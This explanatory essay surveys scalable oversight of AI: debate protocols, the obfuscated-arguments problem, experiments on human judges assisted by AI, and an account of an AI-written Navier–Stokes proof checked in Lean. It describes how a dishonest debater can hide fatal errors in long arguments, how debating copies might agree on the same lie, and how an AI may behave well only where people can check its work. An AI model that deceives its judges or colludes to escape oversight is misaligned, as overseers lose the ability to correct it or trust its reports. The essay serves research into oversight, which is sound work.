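With one adviser, however clever, the program can also settle problems in NP, the class mentioned earlier whose solutions are easy to check. Does a sudoku have a solution? The adviser can show that it does by handing over a completed grid. In symbols, the answer is yes if

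∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some x, here the grid, that makes the judge H answer yes to the question q.

The puzzle editor's question was harder: does the sudoku have only one solution? A second adviser makes this easy to settle. Alice hands over a grid and claims that it is the only solution, and Bob wins if he can produce another. If Alice is right, no reply from Bob will work. Allowing more rounds gives

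∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

so Alice needs a first statement for which, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her.

Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. It includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. One example is determining who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

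Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She then has to give a count for each half of the range, and at least one must be wrong, since the correct counts, 97 below 512 and 75 above, add up to 172. Bob picks a half she got wrong, she splits it again, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge has to check only a few additions and whether that number is prime. For primes below 10^100, this would take only about 330 splits.

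For this to work, Bob has to know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds its best possible statement, however much computing that takes. Counting the primes below 10^100 would take something like 10^50 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, so no real debater could play its part, although the judge could. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real AI systems to reach all of PSPACE.

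### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In one of its designs, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains in plainer terms, the first AI writes out all its work in steps that a person could judge. The second AI points to one step it says is wrong, and the person judges only that step.

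Suppose a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, the AI has to predict whether a human expert would find clear flaws. An opponent looks for a wrong prediction, and a person judges the one it picks. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the number of studies, and the honest AI needs only slightly more computing than the review takes.

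The drawback is that the first AI must write out every step. An AI might reach an answer quickly through methods it learned in training, while an explanation that a person could follow would be far too long to write. The AI could save work by stating large claims and breaking down only the one its opponent disputes, but then the opponent has to choose the right claim to dispute.

### Errors that neither side can find

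In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both judge and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody has found. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which, because working that out would help to factor the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims into smaller ranges, almost every range anyone checks will contain no factors, as claimed.

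Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain why their test is so much easier to check. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They treat it as true and keep adding others until they have enough plausible but false assumptions to support almost anything.

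The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are honest. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument contains an error somewhere, without saying where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says probably contains an error and the other says probably doesn't.

A judge who checks a small random sample of an argument's steps will probably miss a single error, but is likely to find one if there are many. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 100 of them gives a 10% chance of finding it. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, checking 30 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may let people trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified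 by such arguments. Long experience can often make experts confident of an answer even when they can't give reasons a layperson could check.

### Estimating errors instead of finding them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in response, so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim for the next round and predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if his later estimates move the way she predicted and loses if they move the other way. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

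Suppose Alice breaks a false answer into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same trick on that sub-claim, Bob will be off by about one point. Bob has therefore rejected the false answer without finding the error, and his estimates were only slightly off.

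An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires assuming that she can answer the sub-questions correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

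For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the chance of this is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because an error in any one of them ruins it. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, ρ^d is 64 for the drug studies and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

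Without stability, Bob can defeat a correct argument by assigning low probabilities to its parts. The protocol then rejects some sound work, but an honest Bob can still do well on average against a false argument. He needs more computation than Alice, but the theorem limits how much more. Each claim has to be split into only a few sub-claims, because with q sub-claims this limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

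These guarantees concern averages over many questions, not every verdict. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate would be most useful, so training would have to find him another way. The July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem, because the earlier version defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

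### Seeing fragments or the whole

A judge in one of these debates may see only a tiny part of the work. The AI alignment writer Wei Dai distinguishes overseers who see small fragments from overseers who see the whole. Each can notice problems that the other would miss.

Christiano and colleagues describe how a person could evaluate a hundred-page design document while reading only fragments of it. The person asks what the largest risks are and looks at short passages as needed, while AI assistants answer questions about the rest. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this can be enough, just as a novice can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But they suspect that people judging real debates this way would make more mistakes.

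Reading only fragments of a persuasive AI's case can protect an overseer from manipulation better than reading the whole case. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to persuade someone to do something dangerous, so they suggest keeping each statement short and letting the opposing AI expose any attempt at manipulation.

The main weakness of fragments is that parts that look fine separately can fail when combined, as also happens with panels whose members each check only their own field. In the public transport example, one assistant might estimate costs for 50 trains while another estimates waiting times for 80. Both estimates could be correct, but the city can't have the waiting times of 80 trains for the cost of 50. A person who saw only the two answers wouldn't notice the problem unless they thought to ask how many trains each one assumed.

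Laws can have the same problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who wrote laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. An overseer who saw the clauses one at a time might well have approved each of them. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could mislead in this way with claims that were individually true. Their remedy was to let the honest debater dispute the overall impression the claims gave, which helps if that debater has noticed the trick.

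Checking fragments is best suited to work that is sound whenever its parts are, such as a proof whose steps all follow. For a law or a research plan, someone also needs to look at how the parts fit together. If the whole is too long to read, that person has to rely on a summary, which can leave out an important phrase.

### Is an assisted verdict still human?

A person who approves AI work with an AI's help may have evaluated the work, or may only have signed off on the AI's evaluation. If every signature counted as human evaluation, an evaluability ceiling would exclude very little.

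The person must be able to reject the work, but this is too weak a test on its own, because someone who always follows the AI's advice may still have been able to ignore it. A better test is to give the person unsound work along with mistaken advice to accept it. If they follow the advice every time, their error rates are the same as the AI's.

Another test is whether the verdict depends on evidence that the person can check. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the hope that any answer people rely on will rest on something where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The person who looks up the library version and rejects the code change comes close to that understanding. A person who approves code because a critic found nothing doesn't, because they haven't seen most of the evidence that the code is sound.

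But a strict application of this test would also exclude a lot of ordinary human judgment. Hardwig's physicists relied on measurements they couldn't have checked, and the Yang–Mills committee relied on software to check a million lines of proof. It seems more reasonable to let people rely on an assistant if they have independently established that it is reliable, as they do with a thermometer.

Independent reliability isn't enough either. Suppose an AI with an excellent record approves drugs without showing anyone why. People may have good reason to trust its verdicts, but they have evaluated the AI rather than the drugs. This process-focused evaluation may be a sensible policy, but calling it human evaluation of each drug would be misleading.

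An assisted verdict is more clearly human when the person checks the evidence that decides it, would have changed their mind if that evidence had been different, and relies for the rest only on assistants that people have tested independently. Rejecting work because of a confirmed flaw easily meets these conditions, but accepting work because a critic found nothing meets them only if people have good evidence that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

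An AI trained by these methods may also give answers that no person judges. Irving and colleagues say that after training, the debaters can state their answers without debating. Even during training, a reward model like the one in RLHF can stand in for the person most of the time. Even if the model correctly predicts that someone would approve an answer, that person hasn't checked it.

### Who judges the assistant?

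If people need an independent test of the assistant, someone has to judge that test. Having another AI judge it doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to judge that AI as well.

People can stop this regress by testing the critic on problems whose answers they know. For example, they can plant 300 flaws in a set of programs and count how many the critic finds. If it finds them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of flaws like these. But the flaws that matter most may be ones that nobody would think to plant. Carlsmith's worry also applies here, since an AI may behave well only where people can check its work.

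Recursive reward modelling starts from a helper whose work people can judge unaided. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting later helpers to mathematical induction, in which each case follows from the one before. The comparison holds only if errors don't build up from one helper to the next.

In debate, by contrast, the judge doesn't have to trust either side as long as each will expose the other's lies, but must trust that the opponents are about equally strong and really are opposed. Irving and colleagues warn that if both could win by appearing honest, they might agree on the same lie. Even determined opponents may miss the same error if they are copies of one model.

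Real outcomes provide evidence that doesn't depend on any AI's opinion, though people may have to wait years for it. When rentosertib's 52-week trial ends, its results could test a forecast from Insilico Medicine's prediction tool, if the company published the forecast beforehand. One correct forecast wouldn't prove much, but many trials would give the tool the kind of track record Goldman's novice needs.

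## Humans assisted by AI: what experiments have found

To test whether AI help makes people better judges, researchers need questions whose answers someone already knows. The usual design is sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI knows more than the non-experts who use it but less than the experts who write the answer key. For example, people without medical training might answer surgery questions with a chatbot's help, and researchers would score their answers against surgeons' answers.

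If non-experts with AI help do nearly as well as surgeons, surgeons with AI help might be able to judge work that is beyond surgeons alone, but this is an extrapolation. Scalable oversight is ultimately meant for work that no expert can judge alone, and sandwiching can't test such work because nobody could write the answer key. Most of the experiments also use multiple-choice questions, which are much narrower than a research plan.

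### Better than the person and better than the AI

An assisted person should get more answers right than they would alone. They should also get more right than the AI would alone, because otherwise an overseer could do as well by accepting whatever the AI says.

Beating the AI gets harder as the AI improves. Let a be the share of questions the AI gets right, m the chance that the person ends up wrong when the AI is right, and c the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The assisted person then scores

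a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if

c / m > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is right 75% of the time, c has to be more than three times m, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times m. In the 95% case, even someone who corrected every mistake could reject at most about 5% of the right answers.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people had outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people.

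There are other reasons to involve a person. Someone who only matches the AI's accuracy might still catch it cheating, and a test with an honest AI doesn't measure that.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments mostly compared people with and without AI help. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people notice about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, published the same year, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had participants chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Participants did better on both than unaided people or the assistant alone.

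Some of this success may have come from what the participants already knew. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment the difference was larger, at 3.6 against 5.8. If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the assistant, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This works only while people know things the AI doesn't. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because hard questions may simply lead to longer conversations, and on the reading test the number of messages made no difference.

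In two early experiments on debate, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then held longer debates between people who had read a story, with judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

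Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answering questions about a story they couldn't see were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended AI critique to harder work by training a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. A developer who has to investigate every report would therefore prefer the human-AI team to CriticGPT alone.

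### Debate and hidden evidence

In the successful debates, the judges could have understood the text but did not have it. Suppose the question is why a character left her ship. One debater quotes the sentence in which she admits she was afraid, and software confirms that the quote is genuine. Anyone can understand the sentence, so quoting it reduces the judge's disadvantage. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave that sentence out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

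When judging a solution to a hard maths problem, the judge can see every step but lacks the skill to tell which one is wrong. An opposing debater can point to the step, but the judge still has to understand why it is wrong. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges weaker than the debaters on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

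Overseers will face both kinds of dispute. The earlier argument about a code change depended on a fact that a debater could supply, but a dispute over whether a research plan addresses the right problem is much more like the maths problem.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser has to be wrong half the time. Someone who always agrees with such an adviser scores 50%. In ordinary use, an AI gives its best answer, and if that answer is right 75% of the time, someone who always agrees scores 75%. Recchia and colleagues tested people against this harder baseline.

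In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on three of each person's four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after chatting with the AI, still below the 75% the AI scored alone.

According to the published counts, participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, so c was 37.5%. Their overall score was 71%, so they must have ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the AI had got right. c was therefore only about twice that rate, but it needed to be three times as large.

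Of those 72 successes, 20 happened because the AI argued for the right answer during the chat after getting it wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. In those 40 cases participants were evaluating the AI's answers, but a more consistent AI, or one that lied competently, would give them fewer contradictions to find.

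Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both options before chatting. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but the arguments seemed to help on the questions the AI got wrong.

The second study gave people more time and access to the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while the AI's answers were again right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert, so the study tested fairly poor assistance.

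After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer may contain five true claims and one false one, and someone who looks up the true ones could easily come away reassured. The researchers offered later participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but this didn't remove the effect.

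Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the people who saw the answers had scores much closer together. Perhaps seeing the answers moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's own score.

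### Judges who already have an opinion

Debate might counter confirmation bias by making sure the judge hears the other side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

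The consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer. When they started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% switched to it. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with 507 people and a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about technologies most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants in each group started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again produced no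 gain.

These judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues also asked several AI models, all of which they considered less capable than the debater, to answer before any debate. When not told to hold a particular belief, the commercial models were right about 85% to 93% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the people, since many of them took part because they were misinformed, but the gap is so large that better-informed people might well have done worse than the models too.

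Combining several people's judgments improved accuracy. Individual judges were right 61% of the time overall, while groups were right 65.3% of the time when the researchers counted votes after the debate and gave more weight to confident judges. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement, which fits the earlier point that panels should collect verdicts before they talk. Individual judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an overseer who relied on them would have to send most questions elsewhere.

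Neither experiment compared debate with consulting an AI that chooses its own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which human judges using any scalable oversight method had beaten people who simply consulted a modern frontier model in this way.

### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, found that dividing the work between people and a more accurate AI gave better results than the AI alone. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

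The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the people's majority vote. The majority vote decided 280 sentences and was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, to 89.3%, because the 11-point advantage applied to just 15% of the sentences.

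Jain and colleagues then compared ways of helping people with these harder sentences. In this round, individuals were right 69.3% of the time without help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Helped | No harm |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Helped most | Hurt |
| Verdict and confidence score | Helped | Hurt |
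| AI arguments for both verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The harm in the right-hand column is over-reliance, which means trusting the AI when it is wrong and so doing worse than one would without it. Quoted evidence avoided this, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly while people did about as well as before on the others. It was the only form of help that improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3%. People who see only the quotes have no verdict to adopt without much thought, so they have to reach their own conclusion.

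With evidence and majority votes, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested the system on, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new sentences.

In a later round, the raters had improved so much that individuals were right 82.7% of the time without help. Combining their votes with the AI's still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%, but the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A company that chose its form of assistance by testing beginners could therefore reduce its experienced reviewers' accuracy.

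### Judging critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. On a maths exam, people were right 66% of the time working alone, 83% when they could compare two other people's solutions, and 91% when they also saw two critiques of those solutions.

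Each extra layer uses more people's work, so it should be compared with a vote that takes the same effort. A majority vote of five people who each solved the maths problem alone was right 82% of the time, well below 91%. But on questions from China's civil service exam, the same comparison was 86% against 84%, so most of the benefit there came from involving more people.

The researchers then had people judge solutions and critiques by two Qwen models on harder maths and English questions. In the tests with the larger model, people scored 44% on maths unaided and 69% after comparing two of the model's solutions, while the model's solutions were right 63% of the time. On English, people's scores rose from 34% to 67%, while the model scored 66%, or one question fewer in a set of 64.

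Across both models and subjects, people were more accurate than the AI work they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by a few points. A third layer of AI critique often brought no improvement over the second.

AI models did much worse at the same job. One Qwen model gave the right answer 98% of the time when both solutions it was shown were right, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. It mostly accepted whatever the two solutions agreed on. The models were small by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

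### The results side by side

| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Person with help | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55% | 75% | 71% | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | 73% | 75% | 73–74% | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | Not reported | 70% | Unknown |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 85–93% (other models) | 58% | Probably not |
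| Jain and colleagues, unsure cases with evidence | 69% | 61% | 73% | Yes |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues, maths | 44% | 63% | 69% | Yes |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues, English | 34% | 66% | 67% | Barely |

In both successful experiments, people mostly judged cases where the AI was inconsistent. Jain and colleagues gave people the sentences on which the AI's verdicts varied from one run to the next. Across all 1,918 sentences, people with AI help still did worse than the AI. The Qwen experiment left out every question that a model always got right, where a person could only have made things worse, and every question it always got wrong.

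This suggests that overseers should spend their time where an AI's answers are inconsistent, which is easy to measure. But this won't help with mistakes or lies that the AI repeats every time.

### As the AI gets further ahead

A single experiment measures how well people judge one AI, so it can't show how quickly their judgment gets worse as the AI improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with AI systems of different strengths on both sides. They measured strength with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. In that system, a player rated D points above an opponent should win a share of games equal to

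1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which is about 91% for a gap of 400 points.

One study used four games, in each of which a weaker system tries to oversee or outwit a stronger one, to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that all four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

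Debate came out well ahead, partly because stronger debaters didn't make the judges less accurate. Recchia and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation, which is that the questions didn't get harder as the debaters and judges improved. Better judges may have known more of the answers. In practice, people will give stronger AI harder work. The games also had no human judges, so the percentages don't directly apply to people.

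Experiments with language models of different strengths give some related evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In the Qwen experiment, people scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the AI work they were judging with the smaller model, and 3.3 points higher with the larger one. The gap between those averages is about one question in 64, so it only weakly suggests that people's advantage shrinks as models get stronger.

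Using these methods at scale would provide much better evidence, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies may use them without disclosing it.

### When experts can no longer write the answer key

Sandwiching needs experts who are more reliable than the AI. Once the AI overtakes them, their answer key starts to penalise it for being right. Suppose the experts' key is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 97%, with independent errors. The AI will agree with the key on

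0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 87.6%

of the questions. A person who shared every one of the experts' mistakes would agree with it on 100%, although they would be right only 90% of the time. If this person were the assisted judge, the experiment would show a human with AI help beating the AI by 12 points, when in fact the human had made it worse.

Jain and colleagues expect good answer keys to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. Their key came from careful human raters. When measured accuracy is 91.3%, some of the remaining disagreements could be mistakes in the key, and the experiment provides no way to count them.

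Researchers can postpone the problem by choosing tasks on which experts still have an advantage. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts confirmed that each solution was right or marked exactly where it went wrong, so researchers can test whether a judge found the real error or rejected the solution for a bad reason. On some tasks, experts were still better at finding the errors than the best models of the time.

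Another option is to keep the questions easy enough for experts to answer but use weaker judges, such as school pupils in place of graduates. Researchers could then vary the gap in skill between judge and AI while still knowing the answers. If assisted pupils could reliably judge university-level work, that would be evidence that help can bridge a large gap, though only on problems that people had already solved.

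## One result under all four standards: the 2026 Navier-Stokes proof

When AI finds a result that no expert had found, nobody can check it against a known answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published such a result, a 166-page AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so forever, or whether its speed somewhere can grow without limit within a finite time, which is called a blow-up.

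Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so if the equations gave an infinite speed, called a blow-up, they would no longer describe the fluid. In OpenAI's solution, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core speeds up as it shrinks, although the total energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blow-ups by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow. Their construction needed a force that wasn't smooth, but the prize problem requires a smooth one.

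About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He suspects that OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

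### How Lean checks a proof

To use Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language. The theorem uses definitions that rest on simpler definitions, down to a few basic axioms. A small core program then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from what came before. Lean lets writers mark a gap with "sorry" and fill it later, so people also need to confirm that a finished proof contains no such gaps and no extra axioms.

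As with a completed sudoku, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, and the Lean checker almost never accepts an invalid proof. Programmers have also written separate checkers, which protects against a bug in any one of them.

But the statement in the file may differ from the intended one in a way that is easy to miss. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Let n be the least whole number, counting from zero, for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the least number with some property returns 0 when no number has it. A Lean file can therefore define n this way, define r as 1/(n + 1), and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean accepts the file even though the text it is meant to translate describes a number that doesn't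 exist.

### One mathematician and 166 pages

Reading the written proof once would take about 28 hours at ten minutes a page, but two weeks after its release specialists were finding it much harder to read than that pace suggests. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

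A lone mathematician with the right training might still become confident that the theorem is true without reading the paper. The Lean files are public, so the mathematician could run them and compare the formal statement with the official description of the problem. The statement is far shorter than the proof, though the mathematician would have to follow its definitions carefully, as the example of n shows. These checks would not show whether the paper's argument for the theorem works.

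This proof is unusual under the individual standard because someone who can't follow it can rely on software they can run themselves. A person usually judges a theorem by following its proof, and someone who can't has to rely on other people.

### What specialists could add

Most of the specialists NPR spoke to thought the proof was correct. Gómez-Serrano said the Lean code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to have reached a consensus on that basis. They were all relying on the same check, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

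Specialists are more useful for deciding whether the theorem answers the right question. The official description of the prize problem offers four routes to a solution. Two involve proving that smooth flows stay smooth, and the other two, labelled C and D, involve showing that they can break down. C and D allow an outside force, and OpenAI says its proof establishes both. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem down, because they had assumed it made no difference. Some may therefore feel that OpenAI solved the problem through a loophole.

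Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". Few people could be better placed to say what the description means, but his view doesn't settle whether the version with a force is the one mathematicians most wanted to understand. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

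Specialists also disagreed with OpenAI about why the problem was worth solving. Maynard said the aim had been human understanding as well as an answer. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September about AI companies' "misaligned goals". They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. By that measure the paper had achieved little so far, though Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

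OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent mathematics advisory group to help it review and publicise new results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. The group will not advise on how fast OpenAI pursues mathematics internally, so it can't reduce the number of new results people have to digest. It could write companion papers explaining later proofs, as the reviewers of the unit-distance proof did for that result. Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians at a meeting in London in late October were still criticising AI companies for papers that people could hardly read.

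### Two years at the Clay Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its rules clearly illustrate the institutional standard. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute must first publish the solution. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires the journal to have named editors and a refereeing process in which appropriate experts verify each paper. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider articles, conferences and awards related to the solution.

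If the institute decides that a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. It doesn't have to explain its decision, and it normally keeps its deliberations private for 50 years. A solution in either direction can win the Navier–Stokes prize, so a proof of blow-up is eligible.

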